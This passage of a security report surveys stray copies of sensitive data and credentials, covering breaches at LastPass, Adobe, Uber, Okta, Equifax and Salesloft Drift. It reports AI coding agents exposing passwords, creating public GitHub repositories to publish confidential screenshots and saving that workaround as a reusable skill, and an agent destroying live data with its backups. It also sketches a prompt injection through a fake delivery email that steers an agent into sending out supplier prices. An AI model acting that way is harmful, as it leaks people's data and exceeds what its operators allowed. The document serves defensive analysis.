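Agents also leave stray copies of data, including in the saved transcripts of their sessions. If an agent prints a configuration file during a session, the transcript keeps a copy even if the file's owner later restricts or deletes the original. *A missing config file triggered an AI agent to leak passwords* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that a coding assistant couldn't find the configuration file it needed, so it read all the computer's variables and exposed live passwords. The paper also reports that the assistant kept reading whole configuration files across ten sessions.

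Many agents also keep memory files, notes that they write in one session and read in a later one. A note such as "the test server's password is in the deployment guide" does little harm by itself, but one that includes the password is a new plaintext copy. That copy may end up in a folder that another agent can open.

Agents that operate a computer through its screen raise the same problem with images. Beaumont (2026) observes in *ScreenLeak* that screenshots of ordinary work are full of names, customer identifiers and keys, which makes them hard to store or share safely. For *VisualLeakBench*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) built a set of 500 images, including chats, forms and dashboards, to study agents that copy sensitive text from a picture into notes, messages or requests to outside tools. A company that deletes a screenshot may then still have the customer's details in a text file.

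Glow's *PixelLeak*, published on 29 September 2026, describes agents putting such images on the open internet. Glow, a security company, found more than 13,000 internal images that developers at over 300 organisations had exposed in more than 900 public GitHub repositories. The headline of Corvin (2026), *AI agents leak 13K screenshots from 343 tech firms*, gives the exact number of organisations. Glow did not name the organisations, so outsiders can't easily check the count, but it described the cause in detail and reproduced the behaviour.

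In these cases, a developer asked an agent to change how a program looked and to show the result to the colleagues reviewing the work. GitHub lets people attach images to a review through a web browser, but the agents worked from the command line, which had no equivalent. Some of them put the screenshots in a public repository and linked to it.

At a manufacturer with more than 100,000 employees, an agent created a public repository in a developer's personal GitHub account and uploaded screenshots showing a utility company's billing records. At a financial firm, the exposed material included a withdrawal screen for a named client and two recordings of the software staff use to move money. Around a third of the affected organisations had developers using gitshot, a small free program that publishes screenshots for code reviews. In several large organisations, the agent had found the program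 on its own.

Glow tested the behaviour with Claude Code, running the model Opus 5, on a private repository containing a Minesweeper game. The agent had to change the colour of a header and show the result. It reasoned that GitHub could not display images from a private repository in the description that reviewers read, and that it was supposed to leave no extra files in the project. It therefore created a public repository for the images. A single test can't show how often agents do this, but it shows that an agent can do it without an attacker or a hidden instruction.

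The agent in the test needed GitHub to do its job, so the site could not be blocked. Preventing the leak would have required restricting the creation of public repositories or having a person check where the images were going.

In early July 2026, agents working for several engineers at one software vendor began using the workaround to publish screenshots. Within a week, more than a dozen had saved the method as a skill, a set of written instructions that an agent loads for a particular kind of task. They then uploaded over a thousand images and recordings, along with descriptions of features weeks or months from release. Deleting the images would not have been enough, since agents following the saved instructions would publish more with every task.

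Companies were unlikely to notice the images. In 93% of cases, they were in a repository under an employee's own username, outside the company's GitHub organisation, which is where its security team normally looks. Former employees' accounts can contain them too. Some images were attached to a software release, so the repository's list of files looked empty. Glow also warns against relying on automated scanners, because they search text and can't read a password or a customer's name in a picture.

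## Backups and retired systems

A backup is a deliberate copy, unlike a cached page or a log entry. It preserves a data store as it was at one moment so that an organisation can rebuild it after a fault, an accident or an attack. Backups usually appear on an inventory, so fewer of them are stray, but each one holds far more data than most by-product copies do.

A backup has to be complete, because the retailer couldn't rebuild its customer database from half the records. It also keeps data the retailer has since deleted, so if a customer has her record erased in April, the March backup still contains it. A backup can also be less protected than the live database, because it falls outside that database's permissions, as any copy does, and keeps its original encryption even if the retailer later adopts something better.

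Staff also make backups in the course of other work. *DonateBlood.com.au data breach (Precedent Communications Pty Ltd)*, a report by Australia's privacy regulator, the OAIC, describes a test version of a blood-donation website that held everything people had entered on the real one. In September 2016, an employee of the company running the test site sensibly backed up its database before making a change. The site required a password, but the employee saved the backup in a part of its server that was open to the public.

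A retired system is one that an organisation no longer relies on but hasn't switched off. It may stay on as a backup in case its replacement fails, but staff have little reason to keep improving its security.

### LastPass, 2022

LastPass sells a password manager, which keeps each customer's passwords in an encrypted file called a vault. The fullest account of its 2022 breach is *Penalty Notice LastPass UK Limited* (2025), published by the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator.

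The customer opens the vault with a master password. The program turns this password into an encryption key by hashing it, a calculation that is impractical to reverse. In 2022 the program repeated the calculation 100,100 times by default, to slow down anyone trying to guess the password. All this happens on the customer's device, and neither the master password nor the key goes to LastPass, so the company can store the vault but can't read it.

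LastPass regularly backed up its database, including the vaults, to cloud storage at Amazon. Anyone who wanted to read the backups needed three items.

| Item | Where the attacker found it |
|---|---|
| An Amazon access key, to download the files | A senior engineer's work vault |
| The storage key, to decrypt the files | LastPass's source code, in encrypted form |
| A further key, to decrypt the storage key | The same engineer's work vault |

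On 11 August 2022, an automatic alert led LastPass to a software developer's company laptop. An attacker had taken it over and used the developer's login to enter the system where LastPass wrote its software. The attacker took 14 of about 200 source code repositories, which contained some readable credentials and the encrypted storage key but no customer data. Investigators never learned how the attacker got into the laptop, because the attacker had covered their tracks and a scheduled upgrade had coincided with the intrusion.

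LastPass replaced the readable credentials and, between 16 and 18 August, the Amazon access keys. It didn't replace the storage key straight away. Only four senior engineers had the key to decrypt it, which they kept in their own LastPass vaults, so the company believed the storage key was still safe.

By then an attacker had already broken into the home computer of one of those four. The engineer had an old version of Plex, a media-streaming program, with a known flaw. On 12 August the attacker used the flaw to install a keylogger, which records what a person types, and captured the engineer's master password. The engineer had linked a personal vault to the work vault, so this password opened both. LastPass also required a second login step, but the attacker skipped it with a stolen cookie, a small file that marked the computer as trusted.

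LastPass later found that an outsider had opened the work vault on 19, 20 and 22 August. The attacker started copying the backups on 19 August, a day after LastPass finished replacing the Amazon access keys, so presumably the attacker found a new key in the vault. Replacing a credential does little good if the attacker can read the place where the new one is stored.

The copying continued until 22 September. Amazon's monitoring raised an alert on 15 October, when the attacker tried something unusual, but the alert went to a mailing list made up almost entirely of staff at GoTo, LastPass's sister company. LastPass's security team heard about it on 2 November. LastPass confirmed the theft of the backup on 15 December, according to a notice from Alberta's privacy commissioner (OIPC Alberta, *P2023-ND-014*, 2023).

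### What the LastPass backups revealed

The backups contained the email addresses of 1,631,410 people in the UK and the IP addresses of their devices. They also held names for 159,809 people, phone numbers for 248,407 and home addresses for 118,103. The attacker could read all of this data. The attacker also took the vaults of 1,216,107 people in the UK, in which the usernames, passwords and notes were still encrypted.

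LastPass hadn't encrypted everything in the vaults, however. LastPass (2023) told customers that the exceptions were website addresses, the locations of some LastPass software on customers' computers and, in certain cases, email addresses. A thief can use the website addresses to identify customers who have an account at a cryptocurrency exchange, or to send each customer a message that seems to come from their own bank.

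The strong control in this case was the encryption of the vaults, and the attacker did not break it. LastPass says the attacker never got into its production systems, which serve customers. But the backup let the attacker bypass the login. On the live service, somebody guessing a master password has to submit each guess to LastPass and may also need the customer's second login step. With a copy of the vault, the attacker can guess for years on their own computers without needing that second step.

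How long it takes to guess a master password depends on the password. An attacker whose computers can test 100,000 a second would get through the million most common ones in ten seconds. A random password of 12 letters and digits has 62¹² possibilities, about 3 × 10²¹, and trying them all at that rate would take around a billion years. LastPass has since raised the default number of repetitions to 600,000, which makes each guess about six times slower, but the stolen vaults keep their old setting. Changing the master password doesn't affect the stolen vaults either, so a customer has to change every password inside the vault.

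Thieves appear to have guessed some of the weaker passwords. TRM Labs' *TRM Traces Stolen Crypto from 2022 LastPass Breach* traces more than $35 million in stolen cryptocurrency. About $28 million of it was laundered in late 2024 and early 2025, and another $7 million was identified in September 2025. TRM, which sells tools for tracing cryptocurrency, estimates that the attackers took roughly 30 million vaults worldwide. Its post describes the laundering in much more detail than the evidence connecting each theft to a LastPass vault.

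The ICO, by contrast, saw no evidence that anyone had read the encrypted vault data. The two accounts could both be true if the thieves guessed master passwords, which would have let them open vaults without breaking the encryption. Customers with strong master passwords would then still be safe.

A second stolen backup exposed some business customers to a different risk. It held K2, part of the key for companies whose staff open their vaults with a company login instead of a master password. *LastPass breach update* (2023) warns that attackers might be able to decrypt these companies' data without guessing any passwords. The attackers would still need the other part of the key, which LastPass did not hold.

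The ICO fined LastPass £1,228,283 in November 2025, less than half of what it had first proposed. It objected to LastPass letting senior staff open their work vaults on personal devices and encouraging staff to link personal and work vaults under one master password. It accepted that banning these practices might not have stopped the attacker, who had also got into a company laptop. It rated the infringements as low in seriousness, partly because the vault encryption was not broken.

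### Adobe, 2013

The LastPass backups were recent, and the company knew where they were. In 2013 attackers stole customers' passwords from a backup system that the software company Adobe had already decided to retire. They broke into one of Adobe's public web servers, moved from there to other machines and copied a customer database. According to the OAIC's *Adobe Systems Software Ireland Ltd own motion investigation report* (2015), Adobe had introduced a more secure login system in April 2010, and the attackers didn't get into it.

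Adobe's newer system stored a salted hash of each password. A salt is random text that the system adds to a password before hashing it, so that two people with the same password get different results. The backup system instead encrypted all the passwords with a single key, and apparently added nothing random. Each time it encrypted the same password, it therefore produced the same scrambled text. For 1,911,938 users, that text was

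EQ7fIpT7i/Q=

Anyone with the file could group the accounts by scrambled text and see which ones shared a password, even without the key. Adobe had also stored users' password hints in plaintext. Some people had typed the password itself as their hint, and one such hint revealed the password of everyone in the group. The nearly two million users above had all chosen 123456. Security experts worked out the 100 most common passwords from the stolen file.

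The OAIC attributes the problem to Adobe's choice of a block cipher, a method that scrambles data in pieces of a fixed size. But LastPass's vaults also use a block cipher, and they don't have this weakness, because each customer's vault has its own key.

The stolen data included the current passwords of 1,787,100 Australian users and the obsolete passwords of 218,750. A thief can still use obsolete passwords, because people reuse them on other sites. Adobe estimated that the breach affected more than a million Canadians, according to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *After a significant Adobe data breach, customer questions company's security safeguards* (2014). Computerworld's *Adobe failed to adequately protect customers' info* puts the worldwide total at about 38 million customers. iTnews' *Adobe settles giant 2013 data breach class action suit* reports that the leaked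 file may have covered more than 152 million accounts. That figure is probably higher because it includes many accounts that nobody used any more.

The Canadian investigators also found redundant systems containing personal information, and data that Adobe had kept longer than necessary. Systems that Adobe had acquired by taking over other companies contributed to the problems. The OAIC concluded that Adobe's security was generally sophisticated but that the company hadn't protected all its systems equally well.

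### Uber, 2016

Intruders stole unencrypted backups from Uber in the autumn of 2016. The US Federal Trade Commission describes the theft in its revised complaint against the company, *In the Matter of Uber Technologies* (2018). The intruders logged in to Uber engineers' GitHub accounts with passwords that had leaked from other companies. Uber did not prohibit password reuse or require a second login step. In one of Uber's private repositories, the intruders found an access key for its Amazon cloud storage and used it to download 16 files.

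The files contained about 25.6 million names and email addresses, 22.1 million names and mobile numbers, and 607,000 names and driving licence numbers, all of people in the United States. Nearly all of this was data that Uber had collected before July 2015 and stored in unencrypted database backups. In November 2017, Uber said the theft had affected 57 million people worldwide. By then the company had known about it for a year and had paid the intruders $100,000.

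The intruders didn't have to break into Uber's live database. Uber had already had a warning in 2014, when somebody used a different access key, which an engineer had posted publicly on GitHub, to reach the names and licence numbers of more than 100,000 drivers in the same cloud storage.

### Where the key is kept

Encryption would have helped Uber only if the intruders couldn't also get the decryption key. Many cloud services encrypt stored files automatically and decrypt them for any account that has permission to read them. This protects the data from somebody who steals a disk from the data centre, but not from a person or agent with a valid access key.

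The LastPass breach shows both how encryption can protect a stolen backup and how it can fail. LastPass never held its customers' master passwords, so the attacker could open the stolen vaults only by guessing those passwords. Guessing wouldn't work against a long random key kept in a device that never releases it.

LastPass had put the storage key for its backups and the key that decrypted it in separate places. According to LastPass's own description, reproduced by My TechDecisions, the decryption keys were in a secured system for coordinating backups and in restricted vault folders that the engineers used. But the engineer's vault also held an Amazon access key, so one login gave the attacker everything that the source code theft had not. LastPass had also encrypted the second backup and stored its key separately, but the attacker found that key among the secrets stolen in the second intrusion.

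A company can check its backup arrangement by starting from a single account and following every credential that the account can open. If this leads to both a backup and its key, the backup counts as plaintext for whoever controls the account. For example, if the retailer's nightly backup program keeps its cloud access key and decryption key in one configuration file, an agent that can read the file and contact the cloud service can read every backup.

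The backup program doesn't need a decryption key. In public-key encryption, one key encrypts the data and a different one decrypts it, so the retailer could leave only the encrypting key on the server and keep the other offline until it has to restore something. An agent on the server could still read the live data, but not the old backups or the deleted records in them.

Keeping the key so far away can delay staff who need it quickly during an outage. If they lose the key, the backup is unreadable, which is also why an organisation can erase data by destroying its key.

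### Why organisations still need backups

Organisations keep backups because losing data can be as damaging as leaking it. Ransomware is malicious software that encrypts an organisation's files so that the attacker can demand payment for the key. Regulation Tomorrow's *The UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) issues monetary penalty notice* (2022) describes an attack on a British professional services firm in August 2020 that encrypted 972,191 files. A victim without a usable backup may have to choose between paying and losing the files. UK data protection law requires organisations to take appropriate measures against accidental loss of personal data as well as theft, including, where appropriate, the ability to restore it promptly. AI agents increase the need for backups, since a coding agent has destroyed a company's live data and its backups together.

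A backup doesn't help with the theft, though. The attackers also took 60 bundles of court documents from the British firm and published them, and restoring a copy could not make those documents secret again.

The need to recover from ransomware also doesn't justify keeping every old copy. A company rebuilding its systems wants the most recent backup that the attacker hasn't damaged. Most of the data in Uber's stolen files was more than a year old, and Adobe had introduced a replacement for its backup system three years before the theft. Uber may have had other reasons to keep old records, but it didn't need to keep them unencrypted in storage that one key could open.

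LastPass is a harder case because it needed recent, complete backups of its customers' vaults. It could still have reduced what the thief learned by encrypting the website addresses along with the passwords, since the backup would then have held the addresses only in encrypted form.

The two risks also call for different limits on an agent. An agent that makes backups needs permission to add new files, but not to read, overwrite or delete old ones. If it can't read the old backups, it can't leak their contents. Blocking it from overwriting or deleting them preserves the copies the company would need after a mistake.

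## Copies on personal devices and accounts

LastPass, Adobe and Uber lost backups from systems that they ran or rented. Staff also keep work data, and credentials for work systems, on devices, accounts and storage areas that their employer doesn't manage. These are called personal copies. An organisation manages a device if it can set the device's security rules, see what is on it and wipe it if it goes missing. It can't do this with an employee's home computer or private mail account, so it seldom knows what copies are there, and most personal copies are stray.

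### Why people make personal copies

People usually make these copies to get their work done. One of the retailer's buyers has to finish a price list over the weekend and finds the company's remote login slow, so she emails the file to her private address. A colleague uses his own cloud storage to send a video that is too large for the mail system. Neither deletes the copy afterwards.

Verizon's *2026 DBIR*, an annual study of data breaches, covers more than 22,000 of them. In just under 4%, staff deliberately misused their access. Convenience was a motive in 60% of those cases and money in 33%. Verizon's example of convenience is an employee who emails company data to a personal account to work from home.

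Browser sync can copy work passwords to personal devices without anyone deciding to do so. When a person signs in to a browser, it can save their passwords and copy them to every other device signed in to the same account. If an employee signs in with a personal account on a work laptop, perhaps only to get their bookmarks, a work password saved in the office can be on their home computer that evening.

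More recently, employees have also been copying data into AI services. Verizon found that 45% of employees regularly use AI on work devices, up from 15% a year earlier, and that 67% of users do so through non-corporate accounts, down from 72%. If the two percentages for each year describe the same group of users, the share of all employees using AI through such accounts rose from about 11% to 30%. They submit source code most often. If the service keeps a history of conversations, the code stays in an account that the employer can't open or clear. At the average company, more than 15% of users also had unauthorised AI extensions in their browsers. These extensions often collect the pages a person visits, which can include internal ones.

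### Files outside their proper store

From April 2006, Nghia Pho was a developer in a US National Security Agency (NSA) unit that gathers intelligence from foreign computer systems. According to the US Department of Justice, he removed and kept government material from 2010 until March 2015. He told the court that he had wanted to work from home, and AP's *Md. ex-NSA worker sentenced for taking secret documents home* (2018) adds that he hoped for a promotion as he neared retirement.

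The antivirus company Kaspersky found that Pho's home computer was infected with Mokes, a program sold on Russian criminal forums that steals information and gives outsiders access to the computer. Dark Reading's *Ex-NSA Developer Gets 5 1/2-Year Prison Sentence* reports that Russian state hackers eventually obtained some of the classified material. How they got it is less certain. Kaspersky had an interest in pointing to another explanation because it faced allegations, which it denied, that its own software had played a part.

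In September 2018 a court sentenced Pho to 66 months in prison for keeping the material. He had not pleaded guilty to passing it to anyone. An official quoted by UPI (2018) said Pho had put intelligence capabilities at risk, "rendering some of them unusable". A method of getting into a foreign network stops working once the network's operators know about it.

Whoever took the files from Pho's computer didn't have to break into the NSA's classified systems, which were well protected. But the agency's controls on its own staff had failed to stop Pho from carrying material out for about five years.

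The exposed files in the Microsoft case were in cloud storage, not in anyone's home. To share training data for image recognition, Microsoft's AI researchers posted a link in a public GitHub repository to a storage account in Azure, Microsoft's cloud. The link contained a SAS token, a signed piece of text that gives access to anyone who has the link. The creator of a token can limit it to particular files, but this one also opened 38 terabytes of private data. *38TB of data accidentally exposed by Microsoft AI researchers*, by Wiz, the security company that found the problem, lists passwords, private keys and more than 30,000 internal chat messages, all in backups of two employees' workstations.

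The data had been exposed since July 2020, according to *Microsoft AI research division accidentally exposed 38TB of sensitive data* (Paganini, 2023). Wiz found the data on 22 June 2023 and told Microsoft, which revoked the token. The link would otherwise have worked until 2051, according to CRN's *Microsoft AI Research Team ‘Accidentally’ Exposes 38 Terabytes Of Private Data*.

This is a borderline personal copy, because the storage account belonged to Microsoft. But Microsoft's administrators had no practical way to know the link existed. The Stack quotes Wiz's explanation that the user's browser creates and signs the token, so Azure has no record of it. The storage account was set to private, and an administrator who checked the setting would have found nothing wrong. That setting was the strong control, but it kept out only people who didn't have the link. Revoking a token is also awkward,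 because it means replacing the key that signed it, which breaks every other link signed with the same key.

The Record quotes Microsoft as saying that the incident exposed no customer data and put no other internal services at risk. The two workstations had belonged to people who had since left the company. The 38 terabytes are therefore a poor measure of the harm, and the published accounts describe an exposure, not a theft. A workstation backup is still unusually valuable to anyone who finds it, because it includes any personal copies the owner had made.

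### Logins outside the company's control

Okta runs login systems for other companies. When a customer has a technical problem, Okta's support staff often ask for a HAR file, a recording of what the customer's browser sent and received. The recording can contain session tokens, which a website gives a browser after login so the user doesn't have to log in again for every page. Anyone who copies a live token into their own browser can take over the session without a password or a second login step.

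*Unauthorized Access to Okta's Support Case Management System* (Bradbury, 2023) gives the company's account of how an attacker obtained these recordings. An Okta employee had signed in to Chrome on a company laptop with a personal Google profile, and the username and password of a service account had been saved in the employee's Google account. The service account, which was intended for a program rather than a person, could view and update support cases. Between 28 September and 17 October 2023, the attacker used it to reach files belonging to 134 customers, and then used tokens from the files to hijack the sessions of five of those customers.

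Investigators in the Okta case found the saved password, whereas Microsoft never found a stray copy of the Storm-0558 signing key. But the investigators only inferred that the attacker took the password from where it was saved. Bradbury, Okta's chief security officer, says the most likely explanation is that the employee's Google account or personal device was compromised.

The strong control in this case was Okta's main login service, which Okta (2023) describes as separate from the support system and unaffected. The customers' own login checks also still worked, but the hijacked sessions had already passed them. The copy of the password in the Google account and the copies of the tokens in the support files made the hijacking possible.

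Okta was slow to find the cause, although a customer, 1Password, reported suspicious activity on 29 September, the day after the attacker got in. Okta at first suspected malware or phishing at 1Password. Its investigators then searched the logs for people opening files through support cases. They missed the downloads for 14 days because the attacker had gone directly to a list of all files, which produced a different kind of log entry. They found the downloads only after another customer, BeyondTrust, supplied an IP address that the attacker had used. Okta disabled the service account on 17 October and cancelled the tokens in the files it knew about. Two days later it discovered more downloads, which it had missed because some of the logs arrived late.

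The Snowflake thefts of 2024 also depended on leaked logins, but on a larger scale. Snowflake stores and analyses large data sets for other companies. A criminal group stole data from its customers' accounts and tried to extort the customers. Infosecurity Magazine's *Threat Actor Breaches Snowflake Customers, Victims Extorted* reports that 165 organisations were warned of possible exposure. Mandiant, the security firm that investigated, traced every incident it handled to a customer's stolen login.

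Most of these logins came from infostealers, malicious programs that search a computer for saved passwords and session data and send them to criminals. SecurityWeek reports that some of the infected machines belonged to contractors who also used them for personal activities. A contractor may work for several companies, so one infected laptop can expose logins to all of them.

Some of the logins had been stolen as early as November 2020 and still worked in 2024. TechRepublic's *Snowflake Users Targeted for Data Theft and Extortion* reports that at least 79.7% of the accounts the group used had appeared in earlier leaks. The victims hadn't changed the old passwords, which would have made the stolen ones useless. They also hadn't required a second login step or restricted which network addresses could connect.

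The attackers could log in as customers, so they did not need to breach Snowflake's own platform. Unlike Pho's files, the data they stole was in its authoritative store, and only the passwords were stray copies.

### Stolen logins and unmanaged devices in the Verizon figures

Stolen logins are no longer the most common way into an organisation. In Verizon's 2026 figures, 13% of breaches began with a stolen login, down from 22% the year before, while the share that began with a software flaw rose to 31%. Part of the fall is because Verizon began counting impersonation, such as a phone call from a fake help desk, as a separate way in. Without that change, the figure would have been 16%. Logins were misused at some stage in 39% of breaches, the highest share of any method Verizon compares.

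Other criminals buy what the thieves collect. Verizon looked at offers from brokers who sell access to companies' systems and found typical prices of about $700 for an ordinary account and $1,300 for an administrator's.

The best figures on unmanaged devices come from Verizon (2025), which examined data that infostealers had collected. It found that 30% of the infected systems had business software licences, which suggests that they were company machines. Of the infected systems that held corporate logins, 46% were unmanaged. The 2026 edition refers back to this analysis. The sample includes only infected machines, so it can't show what share of all home computers hold work logins.

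Verizon also checked whether leaked logins preceded ransomware attacks. It found no leak within the year for 27% of the victims. Half of the others had one in the 95 days before the attack became public. This is weak evidence of a connection, because small organisations in the data had a median of seven leaks a year and large ones about 20. Seven leaks spread evenly over a year are 52 days apart, so a company would normally have had one in the previous 95 days even without an attack.

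If someone finds an infostealer on a personal machine, SANS, a security training organisation, recommends replacing every credential used on that machine, including work credentials. The employer can do this only if the employee notices the infection and reports it.

### Whether strict rules make things worse

One objection to tighter rules is that they drive staff to riskier workarounds. Kiteworks, which sells software for controlling company data, makes a similar argument against banning AI tools. It cites Verizon's finding that convenience motivates 60% of insider misuse, and says earlier rules against emailing work to personal accounts failed for the same reason.

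The finding shows that people break rules to save trouble. It doesn't show that stricter rules make matters worse, because Verizon's figures include no comparison between strict and lax organisations, or between the same organisations before and after a ban. Pho took files home despite rules backed by prison sentences, but his case is also inconclusive because it reveals little about how many colleagues those rules deterred.

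The objection is still plausible where a rule blocks something people need to do and offers no substitute. The agents that put screenshots in public GitHub repositories were working around this kind of gap.

Other rules give staff little reason to move data. A second login step is a nuisance, but emailing a file home avoids it only briefly. Verizon found that 14% of organisations had a Snowflake administrator account without this second step, compared with 37% for a type of general cloud service. It believes that most Snowflake customers learned from the thefts, but the products differ, so the comparison is only suggestive.

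After its breach, Okta blocked personal Google profiles in Chrome on company laptops. This stops the browser from copying work passwords to an employee's private account, but employees still need somewhere to keep them. The block is only a small inconvenience if they have an approved password manager, but otherwise they may well use a notes app on their phones.

### An agent on a personal laptop

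One personal laptop can hold all these kinds of copy. The buyer who emailed herself the price list might install an agent at home to sort photographs and handle household bills. Her downloads folder contains the price list, and her browser has synced a work password. Common laptop sandboxes let an agent's commands read most of the disk by default, and they can't distinguish work files from personal ones. Browsers generally encrypt saved passwords, but a program running under the owner's account can often get the key. Infostealers read passwords this way, and an agent with a shell may be able to do the same.

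SpyCloud, a security company that summarised Verizon's 2025 findings, notes that many of the unmanaged devices held both personal and business credentials. The buyer's employer can't require a sandbox on her laptop or see what the agent does there, and probably doesn't know she has an agent.

Attackers could also reach the work files through her personal mail. If the agent reads that mail, an attacker could send a fake delivery notice containing a prompt injection that instructs the agent to find supplier prices and send them on. The retailer may filter its office mail carefully, but the notice would not pass through that filter.

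Private data can move in the other direction too. If she uses her employer's agent on the same laptop, it may open a tax return or a letter from her doctor while looking for something else. If the company stores session transcripts, it has a stray copy of her tax or medical details.

Some companies use virtual desktops to try to keep work files off personal machines. The files and programs stay on the company's servers, and the employee's laptop displays the screen and sends back mouse clicks and typing. Google Cloud describes cases in which attackers got into employees' personal laptops through Zoom sessions, then used those laptops to enter the employers' virtual desktops. An agent that operates the laptop through its screen could get in the same way whenever the employee leaves the work window open, even if the laptop's disk holds no work files.

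## Plaintext credentials and how far they extend an agent's reach

Some of the stray copies described so far were credentials, such as the service account password in an Okta employee's Google account. An agent that finds the retailer's address spreadsheet can read only the addresses as they stood in March, but an agent that finds the password for the customer database can read whatever the database contains when it logs in, including records added after somebody wrote the password down. Depending on the account, it may also be able to change or delete records.

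### Copies of authority

When an administrator lets an account read the customer database, the permission is stored in the database's settings. But the database recognises the account only by its password, so anyone with the password has the account's permission. Saving the password in a file gives the same permission to everyone who can open the file. An administrator who later reviews the settings will see one account with read access, as intended, and the login records will show that account logging in successfully.

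One stray file containing a password can give an agent access to a system it was meant to be kept out of. Suppose the retailer keeps the customer database out of the marketing agent's sandbox, but the marketing folder still contains the script that produced the March export, with the database password typed into it. If the network rules let the agent's programs connect to the database, the agent can use that password to log in and read customer data.

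How much harm a copied credential can do before its owner replaces it depends on facts that can't be learned from the file alone, such as what the account can access and whether the database requires a second login step. GitGuardian (2026), a company that sells tools for finding leaked credentials, similarly argues that although prompt injection starts an incident, the damage depends on what the agent can reach.

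### Equifax, 2017

Equifax collects records of people's borrowing and sells credit reports. The official account of its 2017 breach is *Data Protection* (2018), by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress. GAO relied on interviews and documents supplied by Equifax and its security consultant, and did not test the company's security itself.

On 8 March 2017, a US government team warned of a flaw in Apache Struts, a common tool for building web applications. Two days later, somebody scanning Equifax's systems found the flaw in its dispute portal, a website where people upload documents to challenge errors in their credit reports. Equifax had passed the warning on to its administrators, but its mailing list was out of date, so the people who should have fixed the portal never received it. The company's own scan missed the flaw.

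On 13 May, attackers began using the flaw to take data. The portal used three databases, but the attackers searched for more and found a store that held personal information along with usernames and passwords in plaintext. According to Equifax's interim chief security officer, these logins let them into another 48 databases unrelated to the portal. They ran about 9,000 queries, some of which returned personal data, and went unnoticed for about 76 days. The breach exposed records of at least 145.5 million people in the United States and nearly a million elsewhere.

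The software flaw alone gave the attackers access to three databases, and the passwords raised the number to 51. GAO's account doesn't give the number of records stolen from the other 48, so the passwords' share of the harm is unknown. It also leaves out who stored the passwords and whether anyone was keeping track of them. They were unprotected copies, but they may not have been stray in the strict sense.

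Other defences could have limited the damage at Equifax, but they were missing or not working. Equifax named a lack of segmentation as one cause, meaning that it hadn't divided its network to stop unrelated systems from connecting to each other. With segmentation, the attackers would have had working passwords but no route from the portal to the databases. Equifax also set no limit on how often a program could query a database. A device meant to inspect network traffic had been letting encrypted traffic through unchecked for about ten months because a digital certificate had expired. When an administrator replaced the certificate on 29 July, signs of the intrusion became visible.

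### Uber, 2022

The evidence about Uber's 2022 breach is weaker, because the only evidence for the most important step is the attacker's own claim. Uber's *Security update* (2022) reports that the attacker logged in as a contractor. Uber thinks the attacker bought the contractor's password from criminals after malware infected the contractor's personal device. The contractor also had to approve each login, so the attacker kept trying until the contractor accepted a request. The attacker then got into several other employees' accounts and gained wider permissions in tools including Slack and Google's office software.

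Uber's description of the breach leaves out how the attacker got from the contractor's account to the others, but the attacker gave an explanation in posts that circulated online. The Stack quotes the attacker's claim that a shared network folder held scripts for administering Windows machines, and that one script contained an administrator's username and password for Thycotic, the system that managed Uber's most powerful credentials. Dark Reading reports the same claim and describes screenshots that showed full administrative access to Uber's Amazon and Google cloud accounts. The two reports don't confirm each other, since both rely on the attacker's posts. The screenshots are stronger evidence that the attacker had wide access than that the access came from a script.

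If the claim is true, the plaintext copy was about as damaging as a single credential can be. A company puts its passwords in a vault so that it has only one place to guard, but an administrator's login can open everything inside, even if the vault has no flaw.

Uber said it had found no sign that the attacker reached the systems behind its apps, its databases of sensitive customer information, or customer data in its cloud storage. But the attacker downloaded some Slack messages and took or viewed information from a tool for managing invoices. Uber's account is compatible with the screenshots, because an attacker can have access to a data store without opening it. The attacker also announced the break-in on a company-wide Slack channel, which gave Uber an early chance to block accounts and replace keys.

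### Salesloft Drift, 2025

Drift is a chatbot that companies put on their websites to talk to visitors. Its owner, Salesloft, lets customers connect it to Salesforce, a service where many companies keep their sales and support records. The connection uses an OAuth token, a credential that lets one service act inside another without the account holder's password.

The Record's *Salesloft* describes how an intruder used a Salesloft GitHub account from March to June 2025 and downloaded the contents of several repositories. The intruder then entered Drift's Amazon cloud environment and took the tokens for its customers' connections. The news site CyberScoop pointed out that Salesloft published these findings without explaining how the intruder got into the GitHub account.

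Between about 8 and 18 August, the attackers used the tokens to copy large amounts of data from customers' Salesforce accounts. Google researchers Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025) concluded in *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* that the attackers mainly wanted to collect more credentials. They saw the attackers search the stolen records for passwords, Amazon access keys and Snowflake tokens. Larsen told The Record that Google knew of at least 700 victims. The thefts did not involve a flaw in Salesforce's main platform.

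Support records contain credentials because customers paste them in while asking for help. A customer whose connection has failed may send a log, or the key itself, so that an engineer can reproduce the problem. Cloudflare, which provides security and other network services to websites, was one of the victims. Cloudflare (2025) says it never asks customers for keys, but its support cases contained some. On 17 August the attacker copied the text of the cases in just over three minutes.

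Cloudflare searched the stolen text and found 104 of its own API tokens, which let programs use a customer's Cloudflare account. It replaced them all and saw no suspicious activity involving them. The search looked for credentials that Cloudflare had issued, so the count excludes passwords and keys for other companies' services. Only the customer could change those, such as a database password pasted into the same message as a token, so Cloudflare told customers to replace any credential they had ever sent to its support team. Workday, a business software company, gave its customers the same advice.

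In this case, credentials stolen from one company gave attackers access to the records of hundreds of others, and some of those records contained credentials for other systems. It is less clear how far the attackers got with those further credentials. According to Cloudflare's logs, they tested one customer's Cloudflare token on 9 August, three days before they first logged in to Cloudflare's Salesforce account, but the token was invalid. Cloudflare couldn't tell where the token came from, though it may have come from another Drift customer. The test is evidence that the attackers were already trying out credentials, but not that any of them worked.

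### How many credentials leak

GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) has the most detailed current figures. The company, which benefits when the problem looks large, scans new code on public GitHub for credentials. It found 28.65 million newly leaked ones in 2025, 34% more than in 2024. The increase is mostly a result of people publishing more code. The number of commits, which are saved sets of changes to a project, rose by 43% over the same period, so leaked credentials per commit fell by about 6%.

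GitGuardian also found 24,008 different credentials in public GitHub configuration files for MCP, the standard that connects agents to outside services. Of these, 2,117 worked when GitGuardian tested them. GitGuardian partly blames the setup guides for popular MCP servers, which tell users to type a key or database password directly into the configuration file. Users then publish the file with the rest of the project.

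Two of GitGuardian's other samples come from systems their owners never meant to make public. One is data from machines infected by Shai-Hulud 2, malware that spread through software packages and stole credentials from the computers that installed them. The other comes from companies' own code servers and stores of packaged software that had been left open to the internet.

| Where GitGuardian looked | Credentials found | Confirmed working |
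|---|---|---|
| MCP configuration files on public GitHub | 24,008 | 2,117 (8.8%) |
| 6,943 machines infected by Shai-Hulud 2 | 33,185 | At least 3,760 (about 11%) |
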